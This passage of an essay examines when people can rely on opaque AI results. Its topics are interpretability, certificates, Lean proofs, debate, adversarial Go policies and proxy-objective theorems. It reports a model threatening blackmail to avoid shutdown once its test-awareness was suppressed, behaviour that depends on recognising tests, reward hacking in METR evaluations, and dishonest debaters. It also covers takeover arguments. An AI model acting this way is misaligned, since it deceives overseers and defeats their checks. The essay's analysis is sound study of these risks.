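An explanation from any of these methods is faithful if it correctly describes what the system computed. People may be tempted to accept an explanation just because it makes sense to them, but Gurnee and colleagues' experiments include cases where the natural explanation is wrong.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens's lists about equally often for every task. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French", the answers that named the language or reasoned from it changed on nearly every trial. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected inserted foreign sentences. Someone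 who saw "Spanish" in the lists while the model was writing the continuation would probably have concluded, wrongly, that this representation was guiding the writing. Across the eight passages tested, the same readout supported a true explanation of some answers and a false explanation of others.

A readout can also mislead by omitting something the model is tracking. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have been keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the readout's lists until the researchers asked the model for the length of a line.

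In a staged safety test at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the means to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but never did so. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario. When the researchers suppressed the representations associated with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. An evaluator who saw only that behaviour might reasonably have credited it to good training.

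All of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own models, and some of the experiments used only a handful of texts. It shows that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens. Reading a representation gives people a hypothesis, which they can test by changing the representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

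Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that because explanations of opaque models can mislead, high-stakes decisions should rely on models that are interpretable by design, so that people can see how each input affects the output. One of her examples is a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in American courts. In such a case, using an opaque model makes decisions harder to challenge without making them more accurate.

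Many explanations of an AI system come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, repeat the argument that such an imitation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use it instead of the original, which would then no longer be a black box. They also cite a review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations that did little to help users understand the AI.

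The argument is strong against a second model offered as a substitute for the first, but weaker against explanations of a particular answer, because these can leave out almost everything and still be right about the point in question. The "spider" finding covers a tiny part of what Claude computes, but it correctly identifies a step the answer depended on.

The main reply to Rudin is that for some tasks, no simple model works as well as a black box. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can play chess as well as AlphaZero or summarise any document a user pastes in. Afroogh and colleagues, who criticise attempts to explain black boxes, accept that early rule-based AI was interpretable but limited, and that today's systems often owe their performance to opaque internal representations. Similarly, the Princeton team got its results with wireless chips by giving up the design templates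 that engineers can follow.

The reply works only where somebody has tried to find a good simple alternative, and a company that sells an opaque system has little reason to look hard for one. In the invented city, the company could rerun its optimiser, restricted to plans whose rationale the planners can follow. If the best of those plans gave 3,900 healthy years a year, against 4,100 for the unexplained plan, the city would lose 200 a year by following Rudin's advice, and many councillors would accept that for a plan they could defend in public. If the best gave only 2,700, they would have a much harder choice.

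Her advice can also apply to part of the process. A simulation that the planners can read line by line would be useful even if an opaque search had proposed the plan. They could see, for example, how it estimates the delay when a patient from the southern district has to travel further. But this simulation might predict the delays less accurately than a more complex one.

### Explaining the system and explaining the solution

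The planners want to know why the plan works. Even if interpretability fully explained the optimiser, it might not tell them, because the answer also depends on roads, patients and staff.

People can explain a solution without understanding the system that found it. In one of the grandmasters' puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square that the grandmaster would have chosen at once. This apparently wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. A strong player can check all of this at the board without knowing anything about neural networks. Schut and colleagues could explain the move this way even though they were unsure exactly what the position had in common with others that AlphaZero's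 network grouped under the same concept.

People can also follow a program's search without learning why its solution works, as with the English stroke-unit program. Better interpretability tools could leave the council in the same position. Engineers might trace the company's system and find that it predicts queues at each hospital and ranks plans higher if they shorten those queues. This would be real knowledge about the system, but the planners would still not know why the queues shorten only when the stroke unit moves and maternity care is split at the same time.

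The planners can ask the system to explain its plan, then test the explanation as a claim about the city. If it says that the ring road saves stroke patients twelve minutes, they can time the journeys. How well the system explains itself is a less reliable guide. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a good explanation, which is usually a sign of competence in a person, is not a safe sign of it in a language model, because the model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. The mechanisms that write a clear account of the ring-road site need not be the ones that chose it, and a muddled account does not show that the choice was bad.

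The two kinds of explanation would also help the council with different decisions. If the planners work out why this plan succeeds, they can defend it and notice when conditions change, but they have to start again when the company submits another plan next year. Knowledge of how the system searches could still apply to that plan, and might reveal that the system scores well by exploiting an error in the simulation. But the council could not decide from that knowledge alone whether to close the southern emergency department.

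## When it is reasonable to rely on a result without understanding it

The council may have to vote before anyone has explained the plan or the system that produced it. Voting for the plan could still be reasonable. People cross bridges without knowing how the engineers calculated the loads, because they have other evidence that bridges hold. A hospital plan is a harder case because it is less obvious what other evidence would show that it works.

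### Trust and warranted reliance

Afroogh and colleagues define trust in AI as psychological confidence in a system, which often grows through repeated good experiences. They define reliance as practical dependence on a system because it performs consistently and people can verify its outputs. For example, a councillor who has met the company's charming engineers may trust the plan with no evidence for it. A colleague who dislikes computers votes for it uneasily because there is good evidence that it will do what is needed. That evidence warrants her reliance on the result, whether or not she understands it. The first councillor's vote would be unwarranted even if the plan turned out well.

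Evidence that a system does one thing well may not show that it does what is needed. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to mean both confidence that something is capable and reliable and confidence that it is sincere and ethical. Wood imagines a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians. Its accuracy would justify relying on it to hit vehicles, but not to fight lawfully. A version that held its fire near civilians would hit fewer vehicles but might still be the one an army ought to use.

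### A drug whose mechanism nobody knows

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that people can have good reason to believe something because it came from a process that usually gets things right, even if they do not know how the process works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and Durán and Karin Jongsma extended it to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Durán and Formanek list several kinds of evidence that a program is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation itself: tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, agreement between different models, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

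In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can reasonably rely on treatments without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Prescribing these drugs was reasonable because patients who took them did better. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation of why a treatment should work can be worse evidence than a careful test of whether it does.

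A treatment's record can matter more than an explanation of why it should work. In the 1980s, doctors gave some patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress the heartbeats, but doctors had no record of whether they prevented deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

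However, the evidence for the hospital plan is weaker than the evidence for lithium. Every lithium tablet contains the same substance, so the results from thousands of patients are direct evidence about the next one. The city would adopt its plan once, and no other city has tried it. The company has a record only for the system that produced the plan. That record is like a laboratory's history of successful drugs, and regulators still require trials of each new drug the laboratory develops.

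### Where a track record stops

Suppose twenty other cities have adopted plans from the same system and all are satisfied. If each plan independently had a probability *p* of failing, the probability of twenty successes would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 14%. So by the usual statistical standard, a perfect record in twenty cities cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in seven. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

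Even that calculation assumes that the next city resembles the earlier ones, and lithium shows what can happen when a new case differs from past ones. In 1949, some American heart patients on low-salt diets used lithium chloride in place of table salt. Several fell seriously ill and some died, because a body short of sodium retains lithium. Experience with other patients would not have revealed the danger. Doctors now measure the lithium in patients' blood and warn patients about dehydration and certain other medicines. They still cannot say exactly how lithium steadies mood, but they know enough about how the kidneys handle it to tell when its good record might not apply. A partial explanation can be very useful for finding such limits, which is a reason to keep looking for one even when the record is good.

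Reliabilists can accept all this. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026), who are sympathetic to reliabilism, describe a tool as reliable under some specified range of conditions. That range is hard to specify for an optimiser. The company can test its simulation only against arrangements that cities have used, but the search looks for arrangements that score higher than any of those, and often finds them far from anything anyone has tried. As the search improves, the simulation's past accuracy may become weaker evidence about the plan the search returns.

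Doboszewski and Elder studied a case in which nobody can check the answer directly. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, produces images of black holes from data so sparse that many very different images would fit them. Astronomers have to add assumptions to get a single image, and they compare independent analyses to guard against seeing only what they assumed. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers should trust opaque machine learning only where other methods provide independent checks, and they see little need to make the programs explainable where such checks exist.

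They are less comfortable about the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy. Existing simulations of the hot gas around it are also opaque, and a network trained on them could reproduce their faults, however well people understood the network. The council has much the same problem. If a second company used the same simulation and found a similar plan, the agreement would be weak evidence about the city, because any error in the simulation would affect both plans. A second simulation, built by different people from different records, would be a much better check.

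### A proof that does not depend on the search

Some claims come with a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone check a claim about a solution without repeating the search that found it. This evidence works in every case and does not depend on a track record. The simplest examples come from linear programmes, in which the objective and all the constraints are straight-line formulas.

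Suppose a hospital has four empty wards. It can open *x* of them for surgery and *y* for general medicine, and it has surgeons for at most two. Each surgical ward adds 3 units of benefit and each general ward adds 2. The problem is to

maximise 3*x* + 2*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *x* ≤ 2,

where neither number can be negative. The possible plans form a four-sided region, and in a problem like this one of the corners is always an optimum. The corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) score 0, 6, 8 and 10. So the hospital should open two wards of each kind.

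Someone who distrusts this reasoning can check the answer another way. Doubling the first limit gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8. Adding the second limit, *x* ≤ 2, gives

3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10.

Any plan that satisfies both limits also satisfies their sum, so no plan can score more than 10. The plan (2, 2) scores exactly 10, so it is optimal. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. It would be just as convincing if the plan had come from an opaque network or a lucky guess.

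The two multipliers, *u* and *v*, come from a second linear programme called the dual. If neither is negative, *u* + *v* ≥ 3 and *u* ≥ 2, then the combined limits cover the whole objective and the score cannot exceed 4*u* + 2*v*. The lowest such limit is 10, at *u* = 2 and *v* = 1. Whenever a linear programme has an optimum, its dual has a solution with the same value, which serves as a certificate. In a problem with a million variables, finding the optimum may take a great deal of computing, but checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition.

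The multipliers also help a little in understanding the result. They show that a fifth ward would raise the best score by 2, to 12, and that surgeons for a third surgical ward would raise it by 1, to 11. But they cannot show that 3*x* + 2*y* was the right thing to maximise. If a general ward really adds 4 units, the plan (2, 2) is worth 14, while four general wards would be worth 16. The proof that no plan scores more than 10 under 3*x* + 2*y* would still be correct, but the formula would be wrong.

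For some simplified models of hospital planning, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the healthy years any plan could achieve. Hospital planning is not a linear programme, so they solve an easier version of the problem in which a department can be partly open. If the limit were 4,300 healthy years, the council would know that the 4,100-year plan came within 5% of the best the model allows. A limit of this kind cannot show whether the plan would achieve 4,100 healthy years in the actual city, which would be more useful to know.

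### Proofs checked in Lean

Certificates can establish the most in mathematics, where a complete proof is itself a certificate. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps or added assumptions, the theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, regardless of who wrote the proof, unless Lean itself has a fault.

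On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results by an internal model on problems that had resisted progress for a decade or more. Each came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI stated in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

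OpenAI's next large release came with weaker guarantees. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that these covered about 42% of the main results. For the rest, readers had the manuscripts and OpenAI's warning that some might contain errors.

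The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised fourteen more, according to Retraction Watch's account as summarised in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, cites *Scientific American* for the claim that outside experts did.

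Specialists have yet to check many of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals do not establish an error rate of 0.4%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the unchecked manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean verification.

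Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. These failures hardly matter when a result has a Lean proof, since the proof can be checked on its own. But readers of an unformalised result have to rely on the model's record, which is hard to judge from its successes alone.

### What a Lean proof leaves for people to check

A correct Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a school-level example. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. A user gives GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asks the model to put it into Lean. At *x* = 0 the faulty version equals −1, whereas the original expression equals 1. Astra instead uses the correct factorisation,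 (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returns a Lean proof that passes every check. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the argument the user asked Astra to verify is wrong.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result. On 8 September, the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. One estimate in the written paper controls *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, which is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

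Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician therefore has good reason to rely on the final theorem, but the Lean check does not justify relying on every intermediate estimate in the paper. This matters to anyone who wants to use one of those estimates in other work.

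Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could faithfully translate all mathematical writing into Lean, and that the task is strictly harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem that no program can solve in every case. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as the three of them did.

Someone who understands the subject also has to check that the theorem proved in Lean is the one people care about. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, and called this part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. When the Lean code came out, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless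 the solver also proves further properties. This is one expert's reading, and Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement. Running Lean again could not settle the dispute, because it is about what the theorem means. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the assessments from the physicists who reviewed the material for OpenAI as mostly checks that the formal statements match the written claims.

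Even when a proof is sound and proves the intended theorem, people may be unable to read it. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October complained that some AI-written papers were nearly impenetrable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Others found the quality of the writing uneven. Lean checks only whether each step follows, so a proof can pass without containing an idea that a reader could remember or reuse. A mathematician can then use the theorem with confidence without knowing why it is true, just as a doctor can prescribe lithium without fully knowing why it works.

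### Debate between AI systems

Nobody can give the council a Lean proof that its hospitals will work, but the council could ask a second AI system to attack the plan while the first defends it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

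A large sum shows how a judge can settle a question that is too big to work through. Suppose the company's system reports a total benefit of 4,100 years across a million simulated patients, and an opponent disputes it. The system must give a subtotal for each half of the patients. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the opponent picks a wrong one. They repeat the process with that half, and after twenty rounds only one patient is in dispute, whose record the judge can look up. The judge can therefore catch a false total by checking one entry in a million, as long as the opponent can do the arithmetic.

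The method depends on the opponent being able to find the faulty half. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when the opponent cannot, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument in which every step looks plausible but the conclusion is false. The opponent may be confident that there is an error but not know where it is. If one step in a thousand is wrong and the opponent has to guess, the judge will probably examine a sound step and side with the dishonest debater. The same thing can happen without dishonesty, since an honest debater may be unable to point to the crucial step of a true argument.

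*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes different rules. One debater breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns each of them a probability instead of having to name the faulty one. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes a kind of stability, roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Only some arguments meet this condition, and it is an open question whether an argument about hospitals would.

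Experiments with language models suggest that debate can help a judge who lacks information that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. But the debaters could quote passages that a program checked against the story, so judges had verified quotes to rely on. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than when a single AI argued for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge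 could not see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

A debate would help the council most with disputes that depend on a fact it can look up, such as how long an ambulance takes to cross the ring road at six in the evening. It would help much less with a dispute about whether midwives will stay in their jobs once maternity care is split between two sites, because a judge who follows that argument down to its smallest parts may still find nothing to check.

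### A score that depends on how the system earned it

Systems that get good results in ways that defeat the purpose of the test are a problem for pure reliabilism. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it did not. Cheating here means getting credit in a way the task was not meant to allow, such as exploiting a weakness in the scoring program.

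One figure is more than twenty times the other, although the model and the tasks were the same. METR did not regard its June figures as robust, so neither is a dependable estimate of what Sol can do. Someone who saw only that Sol had passed a task could not tell whether it had written working software or found a way round the test. An employer would care about the difference, because getting round a test is useless on a real project that has no scoring program.

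So people who rely on a score without understanding the solution still have to know something about how the system got that score, though they need not follow the whole computation. METR, for example, can inspect what a model did during a run and decide whether it broke the rules. In the hospital case, suppose the simulation does not record deaths during transfers between sites. A plan with many transfers would then score well because those deaths were not counted. The planners could not tell this from the figure of 4,100, but they could find out by following a few hundred simulated patients through the plan.

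### How weak-looking players beat superhuman Go programs

By 2022, the best programs for the board game Go had played millions of games and were far stronger than any human professional, a record that few other AI systems could match. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained a program solely to beat one of them, KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports that the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

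The program that beat KataGo won by exploiting a weakness, not by playing good Go. In its most successful strategy, it let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of its own groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring, though a competent human player would usually have seen it. The strategy also worked against other strong programs, and human experts could learn it and use it without a computer's help.

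KataGo earned its record almost entirely against opponents who were trying to play well. Those games contained few ring-shaped groups of this kind, so the weakness had almost no effect on the program's results until someone searched for it.

Developers then tried to repair the fault. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): a version of KataGo trained on positions from the known attacks, a version trained over repeated rounds against an attacker that was also training, and a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these held up against the old attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. The new attackers won between 78% and 91% of their games, mostly with variations on the same ring. Later programs may be harder to beat, but in these tests, fixing the known failures of a very strong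 system did not fix the weakness behind them.

A strong optimiser exploits a simulation's errors much as the attacker exploited KataGo's. Like the search for wireless chips, its search tends to keep whatever is overrated. A simulation that has been accurate about every ordinary hospital plan may therefore be badly wrong about the top-ranked one, just as KataGo was excellent in ordinary games but lost to the attacker. The council could pay an independent team to search for plans that score well in the simulation but that any experienced nurse would call absurd. Each such plan would expose a fault in the simulation, and the planners could then check whether the company's plan relies on the same fault. If a determined team found none, the council would have better grounds for relying on the simulation, though the Go researchers also thought their defences were working until they trained a new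 attacker.

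## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Suppose the independent team finds nothing wrong with the simulation, and the plan really would give residents 4,100 more healthy years. The long-stay patients would still lose out, because moving them frees beds and doesn't lower the score. Nothing in the objective therefore limits the optimiser to one or two moves per patient.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

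This happens because the variables affect each other. A system that maximises the number of smiles, whatever their size, can fit in more by making them smaller. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* uses this example to argue that the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme of what is possible. If so, the planners have a reason to look harder at the strange parts of the plan, which may be clever ideas they missed or ordinary ones taken to an extreme that harms something the score omits.

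### A model of an incomplete objective

Russell wrote that this happens "often". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it always happens. The paper describes the world by *L* attributes, each a number for something a person cares about. The person's utility *U* rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *s* is the list of attributes and *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

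The designer gives the optimiser a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes and rises with each of those *J*. The optimiser then changes the world gradually, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that some omitted attribute is above its floor in the final state.
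2. Lower it slightly. The proxy does not change, and this frees some resources.
3. Use those resources to raise an attribute that is in the proxy.
4. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the old one was not final.

The proof does not depend on how the optimiser searches or whether anyone understands it. But the theorem does not show that people end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state may not be bad, since even the lowest possible level of the things the objective leaves out may be acceptable.

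Theorem 2 gives the condition under which harm is certain. For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set. This means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, an optimiser with any incomplete proxy will end up below whatever level people name, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

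Because the set of acceptable states is closed and bounded, one of them has the highest proxy score. The proof applies the same trade to that state, lowering an omitted attribute and raising a proxy attribute. The resulting state has a higher score, so it cannot be acceptable. An optimiser that continues to the highest score must therefore leave the acceptable states. The converse also holds. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that an optimiser could push to its limit while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

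### Two worked examples

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and total utility is the sum of these four quantities. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers have the system optimise only revenue and engagement, because revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

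The example must keep every attribute at zero or above, because a negative number has a positive square and would use up resources again. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Optimising revenue and engagement alone raises each of them to √50, or about 7.07, and reduces diversity and wellbeing to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The table shows one path to this result from an invented starting point with high diversity and wellbeing.

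| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Best total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Near the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy optimum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the total rise together, so someone who saw only the early figures would think the proxy was good. When the proxy has reached 85% of its maximum, the total is still well above where it began. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the total by nearly 2 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and the total eventually fell below its starting value each time.

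The loss in this example is limited, because nothing can fall below zero. A second example, which is not from their paper, shows how much worse it can get. Suppose there are four attributes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the total is again their sum, and the resource limit is

*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ + *e*ᶜ + *e*ᵈ ≤ 4.

The highest possible total is 0, with every attribute at 0. (Four positive numbers that add up to at most 4 have a product of at most 1, and here the product is *e* raised to the total.) If the proxy is *a* + *b*, it can never gain more than 1.39 from the balanced state, because *a* and *b* could rise only to about 0.69 each even if *c* and *d* used no resources. But an optimiser maximises the proxy however small the gain, so with a floor of −5 it pushes *c* and *d* down to −5, and the total falls to about −8.6. Lowering the floor to −10 raises the proxy by about 0.007 and reduces the total by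 another 10.

Both examples are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described several ways this happens. A search through many uncertain estimates favours those that are too high, as with the wireless chips. People who know the measure may cheat. If the measure and the goal are linked only by a common cause, raising the measure may do nothing for the goal, just as sending patients thank-you cards to sign would not improve their care. And a relationship that holds over the ordinary range may break down at the extremes. Only the last problem appears in the table, where every number is accurate and nobody cheats.

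### Where the theorems do not apply

In the model, every attribute uses resources that could raise the others. Real hospitals waste some resources, so early improvements may leave nobody worse off. Raising the score can also improve some omitted goods. A plan that reduced infections would add healthy years and send patients home sooner, which would spare their families some journeys. If seeing the same doctor helped long-stay patients to survive, the optimiser could raise the score by arranging it, even though the objective omits continuity of care. Theorem 1 covers only goods that the optimiser can give up for a higher score.

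How much people lose depends on how bad things can get for whatever the objective leaves out. In the invented city, the worst journey a family can face is from one side to the other. Harm to people's health, freedom and lives can be much worse. Designers can limit a loss by adding a constraint, such as a maximum of one move per patient, but only if they have thought of that loss.

Both theorems also describe only the end of the process, not how soon the total starts to fall. A weak optimiser that stopped at a proxy score of 12 in the table would have done the website's users some good. The danger is that designers may then trust the same objective with a stronger optimiser. *AI risk, new executive summary* gives the example of a spam filter that becomes extremely powerful. An ordinary filter can reduce spam only by sorting mail, but an extremely powerful one could do it by shutting down the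 internet or killing the spammers. No filter today has such options, but the example shows why an objective's good record with a weak system is poor evidence of how it will work with a strong one.

This partly answers an objection to the argument about unexplained optima, which is that the score and the goods it leaves out may not diverge among the highest-scoring plans. They may not diverge if the model's assumptions fail. But where resources are scarce, the council should expect them to diverge eventually, and their agreement among ordinary plans is little reassurance.

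### Asking for enough instead of the most

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) argues that it is harder than it looks to stop a system from pursuing its objective to the extreme by asking for only a modest amount. In its example, from the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill one cauldron, and the broom gets nothing extra for filling a second. But if the broom maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, then even at 99.9% it can raise that probability slightly by fetching more water, in case there is a leak.

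*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* works this out for an AI system that must make 15 widgets. If it makes *v* widgets, its score is −(*v* − 15)², which is highest when *v* is exactly 15. Because output varies by chance, the system maximises the average score, which is

−var(*v*) − (E(*v*) − 15)²,

where E(*v*) is average output and var(*v*) measures how much it varies. A factory that makes 15 widgets on average has already dealt with the second term. It can still improve the first by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and, in the extreme case, removing anyone who might interrupt production.

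However, a modest target limits how much the system can gain from more control, which reduces the pressure to seek it but doesn't remove it. If the factory's output typically varies by about 2 widgets, its variance is 4 and its score is −4. Perfect control of the world would raise that score only to 0, so a small penalty for using extra resources could outweigh the improvement. With no target, the system could keep gaining by making more widgets, and a small penalty would make no difference.

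### Are people ever the most efficient solution?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim about future systems that are far more capable than people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a powerful AI would not keep people alive and well merely as a means to some other goal, because it could almost always achieve that goal more efficiently another way.

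Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that values symmetry might not keep people, even though people are symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels. It could turn the same atoms into more symmetrical objects, or into factories that make such objects faster. Even if its idea of symmetry required human beings, the AI would do better to clone or engineer people more symmetrical than those now alive and store them using few resources. They think the same applies to an AI that values truth or beauty, although those goals sound nicer.

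The egg industry is a real example of an objective that leaves out welfare. Hens survive because people still have no better way to make eggs, but farms that care mainly about the number of eggs keep them in very unpleasant conditions. Breeders have also changed the birds to lay faster. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and wanting cheap eggs would never have produced it.

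This is essentially Theorem 1, with human welfare as the omitted attribute and all the matter and energy within reach as the resources. The claim about optima is hard to fault, because keeping people free and healthy would maximise an unrelated goal only by remarkable coincidence. Predicting that an AI would actually harm people also requires assuming that it gives them no weight at all and has enough power to act accordingly.

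Soares accepts that an AI which cared about people would spare them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that some horses are still around, though they are no longer economically useful, because some people like them. He thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care about people in that way.

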